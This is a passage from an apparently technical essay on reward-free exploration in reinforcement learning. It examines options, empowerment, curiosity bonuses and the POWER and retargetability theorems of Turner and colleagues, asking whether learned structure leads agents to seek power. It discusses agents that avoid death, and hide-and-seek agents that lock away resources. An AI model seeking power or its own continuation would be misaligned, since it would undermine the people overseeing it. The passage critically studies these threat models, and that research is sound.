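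| | Mean | Median | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions only | 27,032 | 22,397 | 3,328 | 95,118 |
| With the discovery cycle | 2,301 | 2,070 | 1,067 | 5,793 |

Even the slowest run with options took about a quarter as many steps as the median run without them. The agent with options also spread its time more evenly across the cells.

Options can also make exploration worse. Machado and colleagues measured *diffusion time*, the average number of decisions a random agent needs to get from one state to another, counting each option as one decision. Diffusion time was higher with a few eigenoptions than with none, because the agent could start them almost anywhere and they took it back to the same few places, making distant cells very hard to reach. As the number of options grew, eigenoptions eventually gave a lower diffusion time than covering options. When the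 agent had to estimate the SR from its own experience, covering options increased the average diffusion time. Each was available in only one cell, so the agent rarely used it and kept discovering similar ones.

Machado and colleagues also gave agents ten tasks with random starts and goals. The agents explored on 5% of their steps, choosing with equal probability among all available actions and options. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning and did no harm in any of the ten tasks, but covering options didn't help.

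Each new option also changes the SR that the agent will learn next. Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation*, illustrate this with two rooms of 64 cells joined by a single open cell. When they gave a random walker the extra option of following the walls counterclockwise, the SR rows of different cells became much more alike. A method that groups states by their rows could then divide the same two rooms differently.

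### Which subgoals help with many tasks

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) asked which subgoals would be best for an agent that might face any shortest-path task in its environment. They first simulated agents learning a route through several rooms. Compared with an agent that had no options, one with options for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route much faster, and one with options for reaching certain corners learned it much more slowly.

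One way to compare sets of options is to calculate the probability that an agent would get every task right if it guessed all its policies. In a cell with four neighbours, the agent chooses among four actions. Adding two options gives it six choices, which makes a correct guess less likely. But the agent needs to guess an option's policy only once, and can then use it in every task. Crossing a room in ten steps involves about a million possible sequences of guesses ($4^{10}$) for each new task, whereas picking the option that makes the crossing involves only six possibilities.

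Solway and colleagues prove that the set of options with the highest probability also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts an agent needs to find the right policy by trial and error. In the rooms, the doorways were the best subgoals. Across the four ways of dividing the rooms that the study compared, this mean ranged from 685 to 65,947 attempts.

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find such subgoals. Forty people learned which of ten locations in a small town were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. They were told they would have to make deliveries between randomly selected locations, and chose a site for a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, people chose the two locations at the town's bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others. Every location had three neighbours, and all had come up about equally often in training,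 so people must have worked out the larger structure from the local connections.

This experiment bears closely on whether learned structure leads to power-seeking. People who had learned a layout but did not yet know their particular goals picked a place that would help with many of them. But the experimenters had told them to expect many goals and asked them to choose a useful place. In two other experiments, which had no bus stop, people still tended to think of the bottleneck first when planning a route, or were quicker to judge whether it lay on the way.

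Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested 806 people on 30 networks of eight places, including some with no obvious bottleneck. Betweenness predicted which subgoals people chose better than the measure Solway and colleagues proposed. People might simply have named the places they had visited most, so the experimenters added short trips that sent them to other places more often.

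Correa and colleagues also show that the value of a subgoal depends on how the agent searches. Aiming for the midpoint of a route made two systematic search methods more efficient but made a random walk less efficient, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

Corners slowed learning for Solway and colleagues, but eigenoptions that end in corners helped in the tests by Machado and colleagues. The way an agent uses its options may also explain this difference. The agents in Machado and colleagues' tests used options only to explore and learned values only for ordinary actions. An agent that must also learn when each option is worth using has more to learn, and bad options probably distract it more.

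### How much POWER a doorway has

Turner and colleagues call the bottlenecks that Menache and his colleagues look for "convergently instrumental", which means that reaching them helps with a range of goals. This is a fair description of a doorway that lies on half of all trips. But an agent in the doorway may be hardly any better placed than an agent nearby. According to proposition 5.5, if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

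$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

To see why, suppose that the agent is in $s$. It can step to $s'$ and then do whatever it would have done from there, so it loses only one step. Putting this plan into the definition of POWER gives

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma)\,\bar{r}(s') + \gamma\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

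where $\bar{r}(s')$ is the expected reward in $s'$. Both $\bar{r}(s')$ and POWER lie between $b$ and $c$, so $s$ can fall short of $s'$ by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. The same argument works with the two states exchanged.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, a doorway and the cell next to it can differ in POWER by at most 0.01. Two cells that are ten reversible steps apart can differ by at most 0.10. The hub and the dead end in the six-state environment, neither of which can be reached from the other, differ by 0.25.

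Actual differences can be much smaller than these limits. In a row of three cells, for example, suppose the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Every trip between the two ends passes through the middle cell, so no state could be more of a bottleneck. Yet at $\gamma = 0.99$ the middle cell's POWER is 0.750, compared with about 0.749 at either end.

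The gap is wider for an agent that looks only one step ahead, at 3/4 versus 2/3. But such an agent doesn't generally have more POWER in a doorway. On a grid, its POWER is 3/4 in a doorway between two rooms, the same as in a maze corridor, and 5/6 in the middle of a room.

The hub is itself a bottleneck, since it is the only way to A, B and C. It has more POWER than the dead end because the agent can't leave the dead end. Suppose the agent could either stay at the dead end or walk back to the start. For a very far-sighted agent, POWER at the former dead end rises from 1/2 to about 0.81, because the agent can now remain on the left or go on to any of the three endings. The hub is still as much of a bottleneck, and its POWER is still 3/4, but going left now seeks more POWER than going right.

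The second inequality above requires only that the agent can move from $s$ to $s'$ with certainty, not that it can return. A far-sighted agent can therefore lose a lot of POWER in a single step, but it can never gain a lot in a deterministic step, because a state that leads reliably to a powerful state is already almost as powerful. Large differences in POWER between neighbouring states occur where the agent can't go back. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is whole, while walking across the room rules out almost nothing.

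Betweenness doesn't measure this kind of loss. A trapdoor that is the only way into a large cellar lies on every path into it, so it may have high betweenness even if the agent can't climb back out to the rest of the house. Research on subgoals has concentrated on environments where such losses don't occur. Solway and colleagues used only reversible moves, as did Correa and colleagues, and the theorem that every eigenoption stops somewhere assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other.

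### What options change

Learning options doesn't change POWER as long as the agent keeps its ordinary actions. POWER depends on the best policy for each reward function, and Klissarov and colleagues note that ordinary actions are always enough to express an optimal policy. An agent that can use only its options may be unable to follow an optimal policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose fixed skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

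Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering options may take more experience and computation than solving a task directly, so it may be worthwhile only if the agent can reuse the options on many tasks. The four-room environment alone has more than 100 possible eigenoptions, and the agent has to learn each one it uses. Machado and colleagues suggest learning a few and combining them by generalised policy improvement.

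Options can make a large difference, however, for an agent that doesn't yet know its environment. With a budget of 6,000 steps, the agent that used the discovery cycle would have seen every cell of the four rooms in all 100 runs, while most of the agents with only ordinary actions would have missed some. Finding more places can raise an agent's suboptimal POWER without changing its POWER.

The options an agent has learned can also change where it goes before it has any reward, even if it chooses at random. At the start of the six-state environment, a random agent with no options goes right half the time. If it learns one option for reaching each of the four terminal states, it has six choices at the start, counting the two ordinary actions. Four of the six begin by going right, so it goes right two times in three. If it has instead learned only the option that leads to the dead end, it goes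 right one time in three.

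## Exploration without reward, and empowerment

Many reward-free learners follow an exploration objective, an artificial reward that they calculate for themselves, rather than acting at random. Where they go depends on what the objective rewards.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas call such rewards *intrinsic* in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022). A task reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's earlier experience. Murphy distinguishes knowledge-based rewards, given for learning about the environment, from competence-based rewards, given for reaching new goals or mastering skills. The power theorems describe optimal behavior under a fixed reward function. A curious agent's reward changes as it learns, so the theorems don't establish whether it will head for states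 with high POWER.

### Novelty and surprise

The simplest novelty bonus for being in state $s$ is $1/N(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been there. In an environment with too many states to count, *random network distillation* provides a similar bonus. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. The agent's bonus is the size of the second network's prediction error, which is large for observations unlike any it has trained on.

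Suppose an agent in the six-state environment returns to the start after each run and always heads for the terminal state it has visited least. It visits all four equally often, so it goes right on three runs in four, which resembles power-seeking. This preference depends on where the agent has already been. If it had visited A, B and C a hundred times each and never the dead end, it would go left on each of the next hundred runs. A useful state also becomes less novel with each visit. With the square-root bonus, a state is worth 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000.

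Other methods reward surprise. The agent learns a model $q(s'|s,a)$ of what follows each action, and its reward for a step is $-\log q(s'|s,a)$, which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. Averaged over outcomes, this is the cross-entropy between the true probabilities $p$ and the model. Once the model is correct, the average becomes

$$-\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\log p(s'|s,a)$$

which is the entropy of the outcome itself. It is zero if the action always has the same result, but it never reaches zero if the result is random. This is the *noisy TV problem*: a screen full of static stays surprising forever, so the agent keeps watching it.

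In the earlier examples, each action at the hub leads to a known ending, so an agent with a correct model is never surprised there. The lottery picks one of the same three endings at random, so the outcome carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, of surprise on every visit. The surprise-seeking agent therefore permanently prefers the lottery, even though it has no control there and its POWER is no higher than at the dead end.

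Murphy describes several remedies. The *intrinsic curiosity module* of Deepak Pathak and colleagues learns features of states that help to predict which action the agent took, and measures surprise only in those features. At the lottery, the ending doesn't help to predict the action, so the features don't need to distinguish A from B, and the surprise goes away. Another remedy is to reward *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the model. Static on a screen soon stops changing the model, so it no longer produces reward.

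These remedies stop the agent from being drawn to noise, but they don't make it prefer the hub. Once the agent has fully learned the environment, it gains no information anywhere, so the exploration objective no longer favours either direction. Its knowledge of the hub's three endings remains, and can raise its suboptimal POWER and give it more reasons to go right once it has a goal.

### Even coverage

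An agent can also spread its visits across states as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of its visit distribution. Unlike a novelty bonus, this objective doesn't fade, because the agent has to keep visiting every state.

From the start of the six-state environment at $\gamma = 0.9$, the most even policy picks the three endings equally often, as the random walker does. The entropies are therefore again about 1.31 nats at the hub and 0 at the dead end, and the best odds of going right rather than left are $e^{1.31}$ to $e^{0}$, or about 3.7 to 1. An agent seeking even coverage thus goes right, towards the state with more POWER, 79% of the time before it has any task.

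But the agent goes right because there are more states on that side, and it would do so just as often if the hub sent it to one of them at random instead of letting it choose. Suppose the dead end contains a screen that shows one of ten pictures at random at each step, and each picture counts as a separate state. The left side then has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the agent goes right only 27% of the time. The dead end's POWER is still 1/2, because the agent can't affect the pictures. Even without the screen, the agent enters the dead end on about one run in five, because it can't cover that state any other way.

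Coverage is therefore a good guide to useful states only where the agent controls which states it reaches. A designer who decides what counts as a separate state also partly decides where a coverage-seeking agent goes.

### A bonus from the size of successor rows

Murphy also describes a novelty bonus that uses the successor representation (SR), or successor features in larger environments. The agent receives

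$$R(s) = \frac{1}{\lVert \psi^{\pi}(s) \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the row for $s$. Once the agent has finished learning its SR, every row adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bonus is 0.1 everywhere. Any differences come from rows that the agent is still learning.

If the table starts at zero, the temporal-difference rule changes the total $L(s)$ of a row by

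$$L(s) \leftarrow L(s) + \eta\left[1 + \gamma L(s') - L(s)\right]$$

If $\eta$ is 0.5 and the agent leaves a state for the first time, the bonus depends on where it goes next. If the next state is also new, the row's total becomes 0.5 and the bonus is 2. If the next state is one the agent knows thoroughly, with a row total of 10, the first row's total becomes 5 and the bonus is 0.2. A plain count would treat the two cases alike, so the SR bonus is a better guide to unfamiliar territory. But it still measures ignorance, and it levels off as the agent learns a state. At the dead end, where the agent repeats the same step, the row's total is about 4.0 after 10 steps and 9.9 after 100, when the bonus has almost reached its final value.

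Murphy writes that Yu and colleagues extended this bonus in 2023 with *predecessor* representations, which encode where the agent has come from, and that the extended bonus encourages exploration towards bottleneck states. The plain bonus can't single out a bottleneck once the agent has learned the table.

Looking backwards could help, because the columns of an SR can have different sums. In the random walker's table for the six-state environment, the hub's column sums to 1.45, the dead end's to 14.5 and each ending's to 14.35. A bonus that was larger for smaller column sums would strongly favour the hub. It would favour the lottery just as strongly, since the table is the same, and the start even more. The states with small column sums here are those that the agent passes through without staying.

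The claim is harder to support for doorways. If a random walker on a grid tries each direction with equal probability and stays put when it hits a wall, every step is as likely as its reverse. The SR is then symmetric, and all its rows and columns have the same total, so these totals can't distinguish a doorway from the middle of a room. A bonus might still distinguish them by using individual entries, or because the SR isn't fully learned, so the claim may be right for particular methods and environments. But reaching a doorway that the agent can freely leave changes a far-sighted agent's POWER very little.

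### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control directly. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next $n$ actions and the state it ends up in:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n \mid s_0 = s)$$

The mutual information is the entropy of the final state minus the entropy that remains once we know the actions. It is high if the agent can produce many different outcomes and each outcome reliably follows from its actions. In a deterministic environment, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after $n$ steps.

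One-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, at the hub and 0 at the dead end. It is also 0 at the lottery, because the action has no effect on the ending. If the hub has ten buttons, eight of which lead to A, empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because the definition uses whichever action probabilities give the highest value. The entropy of the SR row failed in both the lottery and the ten-button case.

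| State | POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ | One-step empowerment | Lasting surprise per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hub | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

The horizon $n$ affects empowerment much as the discount rate affects POWER. With $n = 1$, the start has an empowerment of 1 bit, less than the hub's 1.58 bits. With $n = 2$, the agent can reach any of the four terminal states from the start, so the start's empowerment rises to 2 bits, while the hub's stays at 1.58.

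Of the exploration objectives discussed so far, empowerment most plausibly aims at instrumentally useful states. But suppose an agent maximises empowerment for its own sake and can wait at the hub. Its empowerment there is 2 bits, because it has four possible next states, including the hub itself. Its empowerment at every ending is 0, so it waits at the hub forever. An agent that wanted what is at A would pass through the hub and go on to A. Maximising empowerment makes access to many futures a final goal, whereas Bostrom and Turner describe seeking power as a means to other goals.

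Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to search over all distributions of action sequences. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses simpler measures, such as the number of states that an agent can reach within $n$ steps, or the entropy of its state after $n$ steps under its current policy. In a deterministic environment, that entropy equals the mutual information that empowerment maximises, calculated for the current policy only. For a random agent on a small grid with one dead end, these measures were lowest at the dead end and generally higher in the open. However, like the entropy of an SR row, the entropy measure doesn't distinguish the hub from the lottery.

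### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment depends on a horizon $n$ that someone has to pick and that has no connection to the agent's discount rate. Letting $n$ grow doesn't always solve this, because empowerment may never converge. Suppose an agent in a lobby has to enter one of two rooms and then return to the lobby, over and over. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so empowerment is 1 bit, and after an even number it must be in the lobby, so empowerment is 0. In the same example, POWER converges to about 0.58 if rewards are independent and uniform.

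Their remaining reason is that empowerment does not measure control over the path. Suppose an agent goes through one of two waiting rooms and then leaves for good by one of two exits. In one building, each waiting room leads to only one exit. In another, each leads to both. After one or more steps, the agent can be in two places in either building, so the buildings always have equal empowerment. But if the left waiting room and the right exit have rewards, the agent in the second building can collect both, while the agent in the first may not be able to. At $\gamma = 0.5$ with uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring information about the agent's whole path could fix this. That measure gives 1 bit for the first building, which allows two paths, and 2 bits for the second, which allows four.

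The two measures also weight additional futures differently. If an agent can go to any of $k$ terminal states, its empowerment is $\log_2 k$ and its POWER, with uniform rewards, is $k/(k+1)$. Going from one terminal state to three adds 1.58 bits of empowerment and 0.25 of POWER. Going from 100 to 300 also adds 1.58 bits, but less than 0.01 of POWER. The measures can therefore rank risky choices differently. A coin toss between a state with one reachable terminal state and a state with sixteen has higher average empowerment than a state with three (2 bits rather than 1.58), but lower average POWER (about 0.72 rather than 0.75).

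There is a general bound in one direction. Let $C(s)$ be the largest possible mutual information, in nats, between the policy that the agent picks in $s$ and a future state drawn from that policy's discounted visits, starting with the next step. As with skill discovery, there is an average distribution $q$ such that no policy's distribution has a divergence from $q$ greater than $C(s)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much two distributions with a small divergence can differ, implies that no policy can collect more than $\sqrt{C(s)/2}$ above what $q$ would collect. Averaging over reward functions with the same expected reward $\bar{r}$ in every state gives

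$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le \bar{r} + \sqrt{C(s)/2}$$

This is an inference from the definitions. An agent with no control has a POWER of exactly $\bar{r}$, and one with 0.01 bits of control has a POWER of at most about 0.56 when $\bar{r}$ is 1/2. At the hub the bound is above 1, so it doesn't usefully limit POWER there.

High empowerment does not guarantee high POWER. Suppose an agent can choose between three doors, each with its own thousand rooms behind it, and is then placed permanently in one of those rooms at random. The door can be identified from the room, so empowerment is 1.58 bits, as at the hub. But if the rooms have independent uniform rewards, the average reward behind every door is close to 1/2, and the agent's POWER is only about 0.51. If all the rooms behind a door had the same reward, POWER would be 3/4. Inferring good average performance from high empowerment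 therefore requires an assumption about how rewards relate to the outcomes the agent can tell apart.

### Control that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the connection to goals precise. They are interested in how much power a person keeps when a robot assists them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They start with a list of $N$ candidate goals. The agent's *capability* for a goal is the probability that it would achieve the goal if it tried, possibly discounted for delay. Writing $\bar{C}$ for the average capability, the simplest version of their result is

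$$\log_2 N - h(P) - P\log_2(N-1) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s), \qquad P = 1 - \bar{C}$$

Here $h(P)$ is the entropy in bits of an event with probability $P$, $G$ is the agent's goal, and $\xi$ is the path it takes. Empowerment is measured over whole paths, as Turner and colleagues had suggested. The quantity in the middle, *goal revelation*, is how much an observer learns about the goal by watching the path. If the average capability is no better than guessing, the lower bound is zero.

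The proof uses a hypothetical observer who guesses that the agent's goal was whatever it achieved. If the agent usually succeeds, this guess is usually right, so the agent's path must carry information about its goal. That information can reach the path only through the agent's actions, and empowerment is the most information that actions can carry. The result assumes a finite number of steps, a fully visible state and equally likely goals. It also assumes that no path achieves more than one goal and that no goal is already achieved at the start.

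When the goals are A, B and C, capability at the hub is 1 for each goal, and all three quantities equal 1.58 bits. At the lottery, capability is 1/3 for each goal, and all three quantities are 0. Being able to achieve many separate goals therefore requires empowerment.

High empowerment does not guarantee that a person can achieve their goals, as an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. A person has four goals and three steps to act. Under one robot policy, they can flip any of seven switches or do nothing at each step, but cannot achieve any of the goals. This allows $8^3 = 512$ different paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under a second policy, the switches are frozen, but the person can move to any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never. This allows 13 paths, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy.

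POWER doesn't automatically avoid this mistake. If every pattern of switches has its own independent uniform reward and the person can act for as long as they like, they can settle on the best of the board's 128 patterns, which gives a POWER of about 0.99. With the working interface, they can settle on the best of five states, which gives a POWER of 0.83. Capability gives the right answer because someone has supplied the right list of goals, and POWER needs the same information in its distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

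In another example, each control reliably produces the outcome that the person expects from a different control. An observer can learn as much about the person's goal as before, but the person never achieves it. The same could happen to an agent with an outdated map. Suppose someone swaps the hub's doors so that none leads where the agent expects. Empowerment at the hub is still 1.58 bits, because it measures what the agent could do with the right knowledge, whether or not the agent has it. But the agent aims for the best ending and always gets one of the other two, so the hub's suboptimal POWER falls to 0.375, below the dead end's 0.5.

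Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a lower bound of 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of the environments. A state picked at random would match only 2% of the time, so empowerment was a fairly good guide, although they compare the result to a coin flip. The setting was favourable, however, because every outcome was one of the goals and there were no useless switches.

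### What exploring agents do

Turner and colleagues note that staying alive in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. They cite a large 2019 study of curiosity-driven learning by Yuri Burda and colleagues. If an agent avoids death without being rewarded for its score, that looks like good evidence that reward-free learning leads to self-preservation.

A simpler explanation is that death in these games typically sends the player back to the opening screens, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so dying earns it very little bonus. A restart also differs from the "game over" state in Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, because the agent can play its way back. If death led to a level the agent had never seen, the same curiosity bonus would reward it for dying. An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by changing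 what follows death while keeping the agent's objective the same.

Experiments on skill discovery suggest that agents trained without a task can learn skills without regard to harm. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, trained agents in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. An agent could cross these areas, but the researchers recorded a safety cost when it did. One method, LSD, learns skills that take the agent as far as possible in different directions. Its skills covered the whole room and did not avoid the hazards. The researchers' method, HaSD, adds a reward learned from preferences between pairs of paths. They simulated these preferences with a formula that favoured distance and safety.

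They then gave agents the task of reaching random goals by choosing among the skills they had learned. The agents received no information about the hazards during this task:

| Skills learned with | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD, distance and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL+PbRL, preferences before variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |
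| DIAYN, no preferences | 23.9% | 23.9 |

LSD reached nearly every goal but incurred almost twice as much hazard cost as HaSD. This isn't evidence of power-seeking. The hazards didn't trap the agent or limit where it could go next, so its transitions there looked the same as on the rest of the floor. An agent that learns only which states follow which can't learn to avoid a harm that doesn't affect the states it can reach later. DIAYN did worst on both measures. It rewards skills for being distinguishable, and Hussonnois and colleagues note that very small differences between states can be enough to distinguish them, so such methods often learn skills that hardly move the agent.

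In another of their environments, a robot could push a box around a room. Every type of robot moved the box to more places when the simulated preferences favoured moving it far from its starting point than with LSD alone. Learning to move in many directions apparently didn't lead a robot to make full use of the one object it could control, which counts against the idea that varied skills automatically include control of resources.

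Competition produced much clearer control of objects. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward during the first 40% of each game, when the hiders could prepare. The agents were never rewarded for touching an object.

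After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

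Locking away the ramps is a good example of taking control of a resource for instrumental reasons, since the hiders gain only because the seekers lose a way in. But these agents had a task reward and opponents. Baker and colleagues also compared them with agents trained on intrinsic motivation, and found that competition led to behaviour more like the skills people care about. On several tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents that had first played hide-and-seek learned faster or did better in the end than agents pretrained on intrinsic motivation or trained from scratch, though the differences were not drastic. The comparison suggests that a goal and an opponent did more than curiosity to teach agents to control objects, although it didn't measure POWER.

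Franzmeyer and colleagues come closer to testing an objective based on available futures, though the futures are another agent's rather than the learner's own. They trained a helper to maximise the number or variety of states that another agent could reach, without telling it the other agent's goal. In one task, the other agent could get to an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Across three environments, the helpers did about as well as agents trained with the other agent's reward, and sometimes better. Having more available futures helped an agent whose goal the helper didn't know, as the idea of an instrumentally useful state predicts. However, the helper sought those futures because its objective rewarded them, not because it had learned how the environment works.

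None of these experiments varied how much agents had learned without reward and then counted how often they chose the larger set of futures. The six-state environment is enough for a simple version. An experimenter could let some agents explore all of it, let others see only one or two of the hub's endings, and then give every agent the same random reward functions. Agents that plan correctly should go right more often the more endings they know, from 50% of the reward functions with one ending to 72.5% with all three at $\gamma = 0.9$. Repeating the test with the lottery in place of the hub would show whether the agents were responding to control. Fully informed agents should then go right only half the time, but agents with a leftover preference for reaching many states would do so more often.

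## The argument from learned structure to power-seeking

Of two agents with the same random goals, the one that knows more of the hub's endings goes right more often. To argue that learning structure makes agents seek power in general, we would have to extend this result from six states to most environments and most agents. The argument needs five premises:

1. Reward-free learning widens the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about on demand.
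2. A wider range makes the process that sets the agent's behaviour more *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its parameters, such as its rewards, can switch it from one set of outcomes to another.
3. A retargetable process chooses the larger of two sets of outcomes under most settings of its parameters.
4. To reach the larger set, the agent usually has to pass through states with high POWER.
5. The agent's actual goal is not a special one that avoids such states.

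Turner and Tadepalli come closest to making the whole argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They prove that retargetable processes favour larger sets of outcomes, and argue less formally that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In their examples, better exploration makes an algorithm more retargetable, and reward-free learning is one way to improve exploration.

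### Outcomes on demand

Reward-free learning can widen what an agent is able to do, as the discovery cycle did in the four rooms. But to achieve outcomes on demand, the agent needs a policy for each outcome and has to select the right policy when a goal arrives. The random walker's successor representation (SR) isn't enough for that.

Uneven learning can work against the conclusion, as it did for the agent that found more final states on the left although the right had more POWER. What an agent learns without reward depends on what is easy to find, which may not include the most useful states.

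### What makes a process retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision process by a function $p(X\mid\theta)$, the probability that the process with parameter $\theta$ gives the agent an outcome in the set $X$. The process can be a planner, a whole training run or a coin toss. The parameter is often a reward function, and its orbit is again the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its entries.

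The process is *simply retargetable* from $X$ to $Y$ if a single rearrangement $\phi$ reverses every preference for $X$. That is, $p(X\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < p(Y\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$ whenever $p(X\mid\theta) > p(Y\mid\theta)$.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. Let $X$ contain only the ghost, which means death, and let $Y$ contain the two fruits. A player who picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from $X$ to $Y$, because whenever the player prefers the ghost, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple makes the player prefer the apple. A player who always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, however well he knows the maze. The second premise therefore needs a qualification, since knowledge makes behaviour more retargetable only if the decision-making process uses it.

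A player who picks one of the three outcomes at random is also trivially retargetable, because he never favours the ghost over the fruits. But he still has to know how to reach each outcome. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking random outcomes to driving to a random destination, and picking random actions to turning the steering wheel at random.

### Why the larger set wins

Simple retargetability guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour $Y$ as favour $X$. For a stronger result, Turner and Tadepalli define *multiple retargetability*. A process is retargetable $n$ times over if, for each orbit, there are $n$ rearrangements $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

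- Each of them turns every parameter that favours $X$ into one that favours $Y$.
- The results are all parameters that the process can have.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same result, even if they start from different parameters that favour $X$.

According to theorem 3.6, every orbit then has at least $n$ times as many members that favour $Y$ as members that favour $X$. To prove it, let $O_X$ be the members of one orbit that favour $X$, and $O_Y$ those that favour $Y$. Applying $\phi_i$ to everything in $O_X$ gives a set $\phi_i \cdot O_X$. By the first two conditions, this set lies inside $O_Y$. It is as large as $O_X$, because a rearrangement never turns two different parameters into the same one. By the last condition, the $n$ sets don't overlap, so their sizes add up:

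$$|O_Y| \;\ge\; \left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\cdot O_X\right| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_i\cdot O_X\right| \;=\; n\,|O_X|$$

Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit therefore favours $Y$. For example, if the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the maximising player chooses the ghost in two of the six possible ways to assign them and a fruit in the other four.

The condition about overlaps is needed because different swaps can produce the same order. Turner and Tadepalli construct a process that goes to the ghost in three of the six orders and survives in the other three, a ratio of one to one. Two different swaps each turn every ghost order into a survival order, but together they produce the same three survival orders twice, so counting the results of both swaps separately would wrongly give a ratio of two to one.

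The theorem doesn't require the agent to be good at pursuing its goal. Turner and Tadepalli show that it covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, as long as the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one and the swaps don't change which outcomes are available. Here are four such rules for a player with utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

| How the player chooses | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour the ghost | Ties | Average chance of survival |
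|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The last column is the same throughout because these rules treat the three outcomes alike, so each comes up a third of the time over the whole orbit. A player who tries to do as badly as possible survives as often as one who tries to do as well as possible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think an agent will favour the larger set more strongly as it gets better at maximising utility. Learning matters because it adds outcomes the agent can choose.

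Having more possible outcomes isn't enough if the agent can't reliably choose between them. Suppose one action leads to outcome 1 for certain, while another lets the agent choose between two gambles on outcomes 2 and 3, with odds of 70 to 30 or 30 to 70. The second action offers more possible outcomes, but neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the certain outcome is best in four of the six ways to assign them. This also explains the random walker's mistake. An agent that relies on its SR compares the dead end with something like a gamble on A, B and C, so the theorem doesn't apply.

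### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards. Turner and Tadepalli ask how often an agent would leave the first room if someone changed what the game rewards.

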